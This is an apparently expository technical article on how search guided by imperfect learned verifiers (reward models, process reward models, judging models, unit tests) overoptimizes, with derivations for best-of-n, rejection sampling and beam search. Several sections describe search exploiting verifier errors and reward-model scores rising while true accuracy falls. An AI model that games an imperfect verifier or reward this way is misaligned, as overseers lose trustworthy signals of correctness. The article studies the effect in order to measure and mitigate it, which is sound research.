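# Overoptimization When Imperfect Learned Verifiers Direct Search

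## How a verifier decides where reasoning effort goes

A language model samples its text from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at the same problem differ, and on a hard problem a few may be right even when most are wrong. A reasoning system can take advantage of this variation by using more computation when it answers a question. One model, the *generator*, writes many attempts, and a second program, the *verifier*, scores or accepts them to decide which to keep. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, treat the two as independent places to direct effort, since an engineer can improve either the attempts the generator produces or the way the verifier selects among them.

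Many verifiers are neural networks, and they make mistakes. A wider search finds more right answers, but also more wrong answers that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. *Overoptimization* is the point at which raising the verifier's score further stops improving true quality or reduces it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their system wrote many solutions to each grade-school word problem and returned the one that a 6-billion-parameter verifier scored highest. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew to 400, then began to fall. They thought this was probably because the search had started to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

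### The kinds of verifier

An *outcome reward model* scores a finished answer. To train one, Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a generator on the training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions too similar. They then drew 100 solutions per problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. Using those labels, they trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Such labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is still labelled correct.

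A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can evaluate an unfinished one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a PRM only on steps up to the first mistake. Their dataset has 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The trained model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score.

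Because human labels are expensive, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with further sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. A model wrote eight endings from each step of a solution. One version of the step's label is the share of endings that reach the known answer. The other, which they used for training, is 1 if any ending reaches it and 0 otherwise. (*MM-PRM* (2025) lists tree search as another way to produce step labels.) A PRM trained on human labels, as in Lightman and colleagues, estimates whether a step is correct, whereas one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels estimates whether a particular model can still get from that step to the right answer. A faulty step is therefore labelled 1 if even one of the eight endings recovers from it.

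The generator matters too. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on the human labels, but even simple search exploited it easily. They suspected that the labelled GPT-4 solutions differed too much from those of their PaLM 2 models, so they switched to labels from sampled endings.

An *outcome value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, get this estimate without any step labels. They take a finished solution, copy its final label $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) onto every prefix, meaning the solution up to some step, and train the model $f$ to minimise the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$. For any prefix $x$, the output that minimises the total error is the average label:

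$$f(x)=\frac{\text{sampled solutions that begin with } x \text{ and end correctly}}{\text{sampled solutions that begin with } x}$$

That fraction estimates the probability of a correct finish when this generator continues from $x$. However, the argument describes an ideal minimum. A long prefix will rarely occur twice in the training sample, so a real model has to generalise from similar prefixes, and the proof does not bound the errors it makes in doing so. The target still differs usefully from step correctness, since a true but irrelevant remark counts as a correct step without raising the chance of a correct finish.

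A *judging model* is a general language model that an engineer prompts to rate or compare answers, often with no further training. Its score estimates whatever the prompt asks for, such as correctness on a scale from 1 to 20. Coarse scores produce ties, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie rate of 27% for standard judges on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A standard judge reports only its most likely score. The paper reduces ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Some developers train their judges. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the common method, which is to sample written critiques, keep those whose verdict matches a known label, and train on them. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies written verification to single steps in systems that look up documents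 as they reason.

Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker, such as Lean's, confirms every inference in a formal proof. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sharply distinguishes programmatic checks from learned verifiers, which predict correctness and so can still be gamed.

Unit tests are programmatic verifiers, but they still err in both directions. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, which makes it a *false positive*, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Tests also produce *false negatives*, right answers that the verifier rejects. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the collection itself lists as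 correct. Proof checkers are much safer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes them as oracles, free of false positives, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

### Five procedures on one problem

In a word problem paraphrased from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. That makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Suppose a generator opens its solution in one of four ways, and a learned verifier gives these hypothetical scores, first to the opening step alone and then to the finished solution.

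| Opening step | Final answer | Score of opening | Score of finished solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 6 (right) | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| One batch is 2 × 12 = 24 cookies | 6 (right) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies | 4.5 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 cookies | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The first two openings are *viable prefixes*, partial solutions that can still lead to a correct answer. The other two contain mistakes and cannot lead to a correct answer unless a later step repairs them, a possibility we ignore in this example.

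*Best-of-n* draws n complete answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. With these four solutions, it returns 4.5. The score is used only once, after the generator has finished writing, to choose which answer to return. A PRM needs a rule to combine its step scores into one: Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Peiyi Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues use the last. Snell and colleagues also add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. With this weighted rule, the answer 6 wins, with 1.35 against 0.83.

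*Resampling until acceptance* draws answers one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts. If the acceptance threshold is 0.8 and the solutions arrive in the table's order, the system rejects two right answers, then accepts the wrong answer 4.5 and stops. The verifier scores each answer without comparing it to the others, and the score determines when sampling ends. A false negative therefore only leads to another draw, while a false positive ends the process with a wrong answer.

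*Step-level beam search* works on unfinished solutions. The generator writes K candidates for the first step, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b and deletes the rest. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each remaining candidate, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The scores therefore determine, at each step, which partial solutions receive more samples. With K = 4 and b = 2, the search keeps "6 dozen" and "8 cookies" and deletes both viable prefixes after the first step, so every later sample extends a mistake. In a variant called lookahead search, the generator writes up to k steps ahead before the PRM gives its score, to try to get a better estimate. Snell and colleagues count this as k + 1 times the computation of the plain version.

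*Best-first search* keeps a list of every partial solution it has not yet extended, and always extends the one with the highest score. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes a version that stops when it reaches a finished solution. Low-scoring partial solutions stay on the list and can be extended later. In the example, the search extends "6 dozen" first. If the continuations of that opening and of "8 cookies" all score below 0.55, the search returns to "8 dozen", which beam search had deleted. If the wrong path keeps scoring well, the search follows it to 4.5 and stops without extending the correct openings.

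*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a tree of partial solutions over many passes. Each pass follows branches with high average scores, with some allowance for branches it has seldom tried. It adds a new step, has the generator continue to a finished answer, and scores that answer. The search then updates the average score of every step along the path, which guides later passes. In the version that Cinquin and colleagues tested, the PRM scores only finished answers, so the search doesn't use the table's scores for openings. If a pass through "8 dozen" led to an answer scoring 0.71 and a pass through "6 dozen" led to one scoring 0.83, later passes would favour "6 dozen", though the allowance for exploration would still send some samples elsewhere.

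### Selecting and steering

In these procedures, a verifier can *select* among finished answers, as in best-of-n and resampling until acceptance. It can also *steer* the search by determining which unfinished answers get more samples, as in beam search, best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search. Procedures that steer are called *verifier-guided search*, and many of them also select. For example, the beam search of Snell and colleagues ends with a set of finished candidates, and the PRM then selects among them.

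If a verifier selects the wrong answer from a pool of finished ones, the pool may still contain a right answer that a better selection rule could find. An error in steering the search can prevent the generator from ever writing a right answer, which leaves none for any selection rule to return. Steering also gives the verifier more chances to err, since a viable prefix has to survive every round of pruning.

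Steering can be more efficient than best-of-n, which finishes even solutions that went wrong in their first line. A verifier that catches the mistake early can redirect that effort. Yu, Gao and Wang saw a large gain of this kind on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Search with their value model solved 78.7% of the puzzles while visiting 20 candidates per step. The same generator solved 11% in a single attempt, and 11.7% when they took the most common of 100 answers.

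### Coverage, returned accuracy and the voting baseline

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one generated answer is correct, whether or not the system returns it. The *accuracy of the returned answer* is the share for which the single answer that comes out is correct. To estimate coverage at k samples, Brown and colleagues draw a larger number N for each problem, count the C correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the N include at least one of them:

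$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

They average this over problems. The cookie problem has N = 4 and C = 2, so at k = 2 the value is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

For any one pool of answers, returned accuracy cannot exceed coverage, and the gap between them, which can be very wide, is the accuracy lost in selection. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 on the MATH competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The selection method with the largest gain raised returned accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Kwok and colleagues report 98.9% coverage on Terminal-Bench V2, but that figure pools attempts from the whole public leaderboard, so the difference between it and their own system's score of 86.5% does not measure selection loss alone.

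Coverage also helps distinguish selection from steering. A verifier that only selects from a fixed number of samples has no effect on coverage, but errors in a verifier that steers the search can lower it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) therefore compares the coverage of beam search with that of plain repeated sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, so that the final choice does not affect the comparison.

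The usual baseline for returned accuracy is *majority voting*, also known as self-consistency. The system draws many solutions, ignores their reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues hypothesised in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) that different lines of sound reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. In the cookie example, the correct answer, 6, gets two votes and each wrong answer gets one. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of word problems.

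Voting needs no verifier or extra training, and it can use the same samples as best-of-n, so the difference in accuracy between the two shows what the verifier's scores add. It also has no score for a search to exploit, and *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends it where reward models are noisy or costly. However, answers must be short enough to match, and *LATTS* (2025) converts them to a standard mathematical form before counting. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer, so a correct answer that the generator rarely finds will lose even with many samples.

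Majority voting is hard to beat by much. Cinquin and colleagues drew eight solutions per question across 23 sets of mathematics problems, and at least one of the eight was correct 79.8% of the time. Majority voting chose the right answer 71.4% of the time, and best-of-8 selection with a process reward model (PRM) did so 72.7% of the time. With 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH, Lightman and colleagues got 69.6% accuracy from voting, 72.4% from their outcome reward model and 78.2% from their PRM.

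## The mathematics of picking the highest-scored answer

### The bias of a maximum

Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose n options all have the same true value, and we estimate each one with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85σ with three options, 1.54σ with ten, and 3.24σ with a thousand.

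The chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so among n draws about $ne^{-z^2/2}$ lie above z. The largest draw is near the level where that number drops to one, which is $z=\sqrt{2\log n}$ with natural logarithms. The bias is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. This estimate is too high at practical sample sizes (3.72σ at n = 1,000, compared with a true value of 3.24σ), but it correctly shows that the bias grows slowly. Going from a thousand draws to a million multiplies the estimate by only about 1.4.

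Thrun and Schwartz described the problem for reinforcement learning in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow it. If n following actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, that highest estimate is too high by ε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, and the excess carries over into later updates. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general effect the *optimizer's curse*. A person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures but kept the finding that the shortfall shrinks as the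 options' true values move further apart.

Disappointment alone is not overoptimization. The winner's score can be badly inflated while the winner is still the best available choice. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on verifiers that choose among candidate actions, works out how much of the gain is real when true quality has standard deviation σ_G and the verifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_V. If z_n is the average maximum of n standard Gaussian draws, selection raises true quality by

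$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_V^2}}\;z_n .$$

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states the same result in terms of the correlation ρ between score and true quality: selection improves true quality by a fraction ρ of the improvement a perfect verifier would achieve with the same samples. At ρ = 0.5, best-of-n needs almost 600 samples to match what a perfect verifier gets from 10. But in this model, true quality never falls as n grows.

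So noise alone does not explain a decline. The same paper also ran a synthetic test in which search could exploit structure in the verifier's errors. With a verifier whose measured correlation was about 0.50, search at 4,096 samples achieved only about 32% of the gain it achieved with a perfect verifier. Correlation describes the whole range of scores, whereas best-of-n with a large n depends almost entirely on the highest ones.

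### The exact chance of a correct answer

For problems with right and wrong answers, we can calculate best-of-n's accuracy exactly. Let p be the chance that a single sample is correct. The scores of correct answers have density $f_c(s)$, and $F_c(s)$ is the share of correct answers that score below s. The corresponding functions for wrong answers are $f_w(s)$ and $F_w(s)$.

Take one particular sample. It is correct with probability p, and its score is then near s with density $f_c(s)$. It wins if the other n−1 samples all score below s, and each of them does so with probability $pF_c(s)+(1-p)F_w(s)$. Any of the n samples could be the winner, so we multiply by n and add up over all scores:

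$$P_n = n\,p\int f_c(s)\,\big[p\,F_c(s)+(1-p)\,F_w(s)\big]^{\,n-1}\,ds$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula for independent samples without ties. At n = 2 it simplifies to

$$P_2 = p + p(1-p)(2A-1),$$

where A is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two samples are better than one whenever A is above one half, so the first step depends on an ordinary pairwise comparison.

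Large n depends on something else. If the highest score in the pool is s, the chance that the winner is correct is

$$\eta(s)=\frac{p\,f_c(s)}{p\,f_c(s)+(1-p)\,f_w(s)} .$$

The accuracy $P_n$ is the average value of η at the highest of the n scores drawn. As n grows, that score moves towards the top of the range, and $P_n$ approaches the limit of η there. This limit does not depend on how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect answers at lower scores.

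Verifiers with coarse scores behave the same way. If a judging model gives whole-number scores up to 20, a large enough pool will contain several 20s. If ties are broken at random, the chance of picking a correct answer equals the share of 20s that are correct. Suppose half of all sampled answers are correct (p = 0.5), and the judge gives a 20 to 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Accuracy then levels off at 75% as the pool grows.

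### Competition between two tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a competition between two maximum scores. If each sample is correct with probability p, a pool of n samples contains about np correct answers and n(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct answers, $M_c$, exceeds the highest among the wrong ones, $M_w$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws, describes how each maximum behaves.

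Suppose both sets of scores are Gaussian, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. By the argument about biased maxima, the largest of m such scores lies near $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Because $\log(np)=\log n+\log p$, the fixed term $\log p$ matters less and less as n grows, and to leading order

$$M_c-M_w\;\approx\;(\mu_c-\mu_w)+(\sigma_c-\sigma_w)\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

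The difference in means stays fixed while the other term keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins, whatever the means. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins, because the random fluctuation of each maximum shrinks as n grows. The value of p does not affect which group wins. A generator that is right 90% of the time still falls to zero accuracy if its wrong answers have the wider Gaussian spread, though this takes more samples.

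In the Gaussian case, the change from one sample to two depends only on the means. Combining this change with the limit gives the four phases of Yano and colleagues.

| Phase | Gaussian condition | From n = 1 to n = 2 | Limit | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iA | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c ≥ σ_w | rises | 1 | steady improvement |
| iB | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c > σ_w | falls | 1 | fall, then recovery |
| iiA | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c < σ_w | rises | 0 | rise, then decline |
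| iiB | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c ≤ σ_w | falls | 0 | steady decline |

Phase iiA is overoptimization. The verifier scores correct answers higher on average, so a small search helps. But its scores for wrong answers vary more, so a large search finds wrong answers with extremely high scores. The general theorem also covers non-Gaussian scores and allows a critical case in which accuracy settles strictly between 0 and 1.

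Setting the approximate gap between the maxima to zero gives the crossover in phase iiA:

$$n^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Take μ_c = 1, μ_w = 0, σ_c = 1 and p = 0.5. If σ_w = 1.5, n* is e², or about 7. If σ_w = 1.25, it is e⁸, or about 3,000. Both cases have a limit of zero. The exact integral gives these accuracies:

| Samples n | σ_w = 1.5 | σ_w = 1.25 |
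|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 62% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | 45% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 63% |

The function η explains the decline. With σ_w = 1.5, an answer that scores 1.8 is correct 69% of the time, the highest rate at any score. The chance is back to 50% at a score of 3.5 and drops to about 11% at 5, so a search that regularly finds answers scoring 5 is mostly finding wrong ones.

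The table also shows that n* is only a rough guide to the best n. With σ_w = 1.5, accuracy peaks at n = 5, close to the n* of 7. With σ_w = 1.25, it peaks at around n = 30, a hundredth of n*, and has fallen 11 points by n = 3,000. Yano and colleagues say that n* marks a crossover, not the exact optimum, although it was close to the best n in their own synthetic tests.

The mismatch has two causes. First, accuracy starts to fall while a correct answer still usually gets the highest score, so the peak comes before the crossover. Second, the leading-order formula misplaces the crossover. With σ_w = 1.5, the formula gives n = 7, but the score that one correct answer in the pool should exceed equals the score that one wrong answer should exceed at n ≈ 88. These errors have opposite signs, and how well they cancel depends on the parameter values. I would not use n* to set a budget without checking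 it against labelled answers, though Yano and colleagues base a stopping rule on it.

Even when the failure rate of best-of-n approaches zero as n grows, it can do so slowly. A perfect verifier fails only if every sample is wrong, so at p = 0.5 its failure rate is 0.1% after ten samples. In the same example with equal spreads (σ_w = 1), best-of-n with the imperfect verifier fails about 3% of the time after a thousand samples. Yano and colleagues show that with Gaussian scores, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of n when correct answers have the wider spread, while a perfect verifier's failure rate falls exponentially.

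These results depend on the shape of the score distributions' tails, the regions far from the centre where data are scarce. Iyengar applied the exact formula to an AI agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. The formula predicted an accuracy 5 points too high when the tails were taken from observed scores, and 7 points too low when they were assumed to be Gaussian.

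### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as with incomes and financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The paper models the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and lets the selection pressure grow without limit.

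Their paper mainly concerns training, where developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They prove that this penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no measured drift and no gain in true value. They also study a simpler selection method that keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t, which is closer to best-of-n but not identical to it. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining outputs returns to its starting level as t rises. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from one enormous error, which is as likely to occur in a poor output as in a good one.

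If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and V has no upper bound, the average true value instead grows without limit. This can fail when the errors are not independent. In a counterexample from the paper, V is a standard Gaussian, and the verifier is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every V, but nearly all the extreme scores come from that range, so the true value of the selected outputs cannot exceed 1.

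The function η extends these results to right and wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1 and a wrong one 0, plus an independent error with the same distribution for both, and let p = 0.5. If the error is Gaussian, accuracy tends to 100% as more answers are sampled. If its density falls as $e^{-s}$, correct answers are e times as common as wrong ones at every high score, and accuracy levels off at 73%. If it falls as a power of s, a shift of 1 has a negligible effect far out in the tail, so accuracy rises at first and then falls back towards 50%. Independent heavy-tailed errors can therefore remove all the benefit of search, but they do not push accuracy below that of a single sample. Accuracy falls below that level only when wrong answers dominate the top scores, as in phase iiA.

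Yano and colleagues reply that a heavy tail is harmless if it comes from the correct answers. Suppose the chance of scoring above s is $s^{-2}$ for correct answers and $s^{-3}$ for wrong ones. The largest of m scores then grows roughly as $m^{1/2}$ for correct answers and only $m^{1/3}$ for wrong ones, so accuracy tends to 100% even though the combined scores have a heavy tail. This does not contradict Kwa and colleagues, whose result concerns errors that are independent of true value, but it does mean that a plot of all the scores together cannot show whether a heavy tail is harmful, because the plot does not show which answers make up the tail.

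The evidence on actual reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly Gaussian. That sample gives little information about scores rarer than one in 16,000, so they also used an adversarial method to search for high-scoring text, but the rewards they found were small. Because other researchers had seen overoptimization with reward models, Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value causes it. The Gaussian examples with σ_w > σ_c have this kind of dependence, since the size of the error varies with whether the answer is correct.

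### The ceiling for accept-or-reject verifiers

Unit tests and many judging models simply accept or reject. Let t be the *true positive rate*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)f. Resampling until acceptance therefore returns a correct answer with probability

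$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

If a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers (t = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10), 70% of the answers it accepts are correct at p = 0.2, but only 16% are at p = 0.02. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases. On the harder problem, wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, so the tenth of them that the verifier accepts still outnumber the correct answers.

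The number of samples does not appear in the formula. With a limit of n draws, and counting a run without any acceptance as a failure, Iyengar shows that accuracy equals this ceiling times the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample:

$$\frac{p\,t}{a}\,\big(1-(1-a)^n\big),\qquad a=p\,t+(1-p)\,f .$$

On the harder problem, accuracy is 12% with ten draws and 16% with fifty, and further draws add almost nothing. With a fixed accept-or-reject rule, accuracy levels off as n grows but never falls. Stroebl and colleagues, who tested this limit with unit tests, note that resampling cannot lower the false positive rate.

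A better verifier can raise the ceiling, but reducing false positives helps far more than reducing false negatives. On the harder problem, eliminating false negatives raises the ceiling only from 16% to 17%. Reaching 90% with t unchanged would require cutting f from 10% to about 0.2%. False positives matter less at small budgets, since Iyengar proves that they reduce accuracy by at most nf. If f is 0.001, they lower the accuracy of a ten-sample search by at most one percentage point.

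Asking a judging model several times and taking the majority verdict may not help either. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on any call, and the rest have a 5% chance. The judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but the majority of many calls accepts 60%, because repetition makes a likely mistake nearly certain. At p = 0.4, the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. In general, more calls lower the ceiling when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

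The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using average rates for a whole benchmark gives too high a figure. If t exceeds f and both stay the same across problems, the ceiling is a concave function of p, so its average over problems is lower than its value at the average p. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) randomly flipped a perfect grader's verdicts on GSM8K and used the result to choose among 32 samples. Choosing at random gave about 21% accuracy, and the perfect grader gave 77%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, accuracy was 53%, whereas the formula predicts 70% if every problem has p = 0.21. With 30% flipped, accuracy was 29%, against a predicted 38%. Part of the shortfall comes from problems for which none of the 32 samples was correct.

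### Both procedures on one curve

Setting a threshold turns a verifier that gives scores into one that accepts or rejects answers. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate, and plotting one rate against the other gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given problem, this curve and p together determine the accuracy of both best-of-n and resampling until acceptance, which they call rejection sampling.

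Let T(F) denote the true positive rate at false positive rate F. The accuracy of rejection sampling is given by the formula already derived, with T(F) in place of t and F in place of f. Rejection sampling takes 1/(pT(F) + (1−p)F) draws on average, so a stricter threshold requires more draws.

For best-of-n, it is easier to calculate the chance that a wrong answer wins. Take a wrong answer that a fraction F of wrong answers outscore. Another sample scores below it with probability

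$$\psi(F)=(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F)).$$

Since F is uniformly distributed for a randomly drawn wrong answer, the accuracy is

$$P_n=1-(1-p)\,n\int_0^1\psi(F)^{\,n-1}\,dF .$$

This is the earlier integral over scores in another form. With a perfect verifier, T(F) = 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one sample is correct. The formula is exact, whereas Huang and colleagues (2025) bound best-of-n's performance using the verifier's mean squared error.

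The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold s is $f_c(s)/f_w(s)$, the relative frequency of correct and wrong answers at that score. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), both procedures approach the same limit:

$$\frac{p\,T'(0)}{p\,T'(0)+(1-p)}$$

The curve is concave if this slope only decreases from left to right, which means that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n's accuracy never falls as n grows if the curve is concave. Best-of-n can therefore overoptimize only if the curve is non-concave, so that over some range of scores, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be correct. With σ_w = 1.5, that range begins at a score of 1.8.

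With a concave curve, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. For example, with a perfect verifier and p = 0.5, rejection sampling needs two draws on average and always returns a correct answer, while best-of-2 is right only 75% of the time. Rejection sampling stops after one draw when that draw is good, which leaves more draws for runs that start badly.

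The advantage can persist when the curve is not concave. In the example with σ_w = 1.5, a threshold of 1.25 gives 66% accuracy with 3.3 draws on average, slightly better than best-of-n achieves at any n. But raising the threshold to 3 brings accuracy back to 50% and increases the average number of draws to 44. Too high a threshold reduces accuracy just as too large an n does in best-of-n, and choosing a good threshold requires some advance knowledge of the scores. The number of draws also varies from run to run, and the draws are harder to make in parallel.

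To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues took individual questions, drew 1,000 answers to each, and had language models score them. The predicted accuracies closely matched simulations of best-of-n and rejection sampling. But the team estimated the ROC curves from the same answers they used in the simulations, so the match is stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the theory can forecast accuracy. On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, rejection sampling capped at 25 draws beat best-of-n at small budgets, and the gap closed at larger ones.

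Accuracy at large budgets is hard to forecast from accuracy at small ones because the two depend on different parts of the curve. Small budgets depend heavily on the upper right, where the verifier accepts nearly everything, while large budgets depend on the part near the origin, and knowing one part reveals little about the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a best-of-n curve levels off below 100%, other verifiers could match it as closely as desired up to any chosen n and then go on to 0% or to 100%. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples and then separated. The two Gaussian examples also separate, differing by about one point at n = 2 and by 46 points at n = 1,000.

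## The mathematics of pruning and expanding partial solutions

The formulas for best-of-n and rejection sampling assume that the verifier scores fresh samples from the generator. When the verifier guides a search, its scores determine which candidates are kept at every step, and beam search never returns to a prefix it has deleted. The candidates at step five are continuations of whatever scored highest at steps one to four, rather than fresh samples, so an early scoring mistake affects everything the verifier scores later.

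### The risk in one step

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a lower bound on the chance that one step of such a search goes wrong. It begins with greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefix. In the paper's model, a prefix's score is its baseline (its true value plus a fixed bias) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each candidate. Suppose $N_\star$ candidates are viable and $N_-$ are not, and let Γ be the largest amount by which any viable candidate's baseline exceeds any non-viable candidate's.

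The proof sets a cutoff at a distance λ from the highest viable baseline, where λ can be negative. The search must go wrong if every viable candidate scores below the cutoff and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. A viable candidate stays below the cutoff whenever its noise is less than λ. This has probability Φ(λ/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. No non-viable baseline lies more than Γ below the highest viable one, so a non-viable candidate clears the cutoff whenever its noise exceeds Γ + λ. Because the noise is independent, the probabilities multiply:

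$$\Pr(\text{search keeps a non-viable prefix})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_\star}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_-}\right]$$

The bound holds for every λ and is tightest at the λ that maximizes the right-hand side. With one viable candidate, fifteen non-viable ones and Γ = 2σ, the best λ is close to −0.5σ. The viable candidate then falls below the cutoff 31% of the time, and at least one of the fifteen non-viable candidates exceeds it 65% of the time. The bound is the product of these probabilities, about 20%.

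The true risk can be much higher. If all fifteen non-viable candidates trail by exactly 2σ, the search picks one of them 41% of the time. The bound is also sensitive to irrelevant candidates, because the worst non-viable candidate determines Γ. Adding one candidate that trails by 10σ brings the bound almost to zero but hardly changes the risk. Joo and Klabjan call Γ conservative for this reason. A low bound therefore does not mean that a search is safe.

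### Compounding over depth

A greedy search succeeds only if it keeps a viable prefix at every step. If the chance of failure at step t is at least $\delta_t$ whatever happened before, the chance of lasting T steps is at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t).$$

If each of ten steps carries a 20% risk, the chance of surviving all ten is at most 11%. At the actual risk of 41% per step, that chance is about 0.6%.

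In this model, the danger grows with depth only because there are more steps. Joo and Klabjan assume that noise and bias never increase with depth, since a verifier can judge a nearly finished solution more easily than an opening line. If the gap between viable and non-viable candidates stays the same at every depth, the early choices are the most dangerous.

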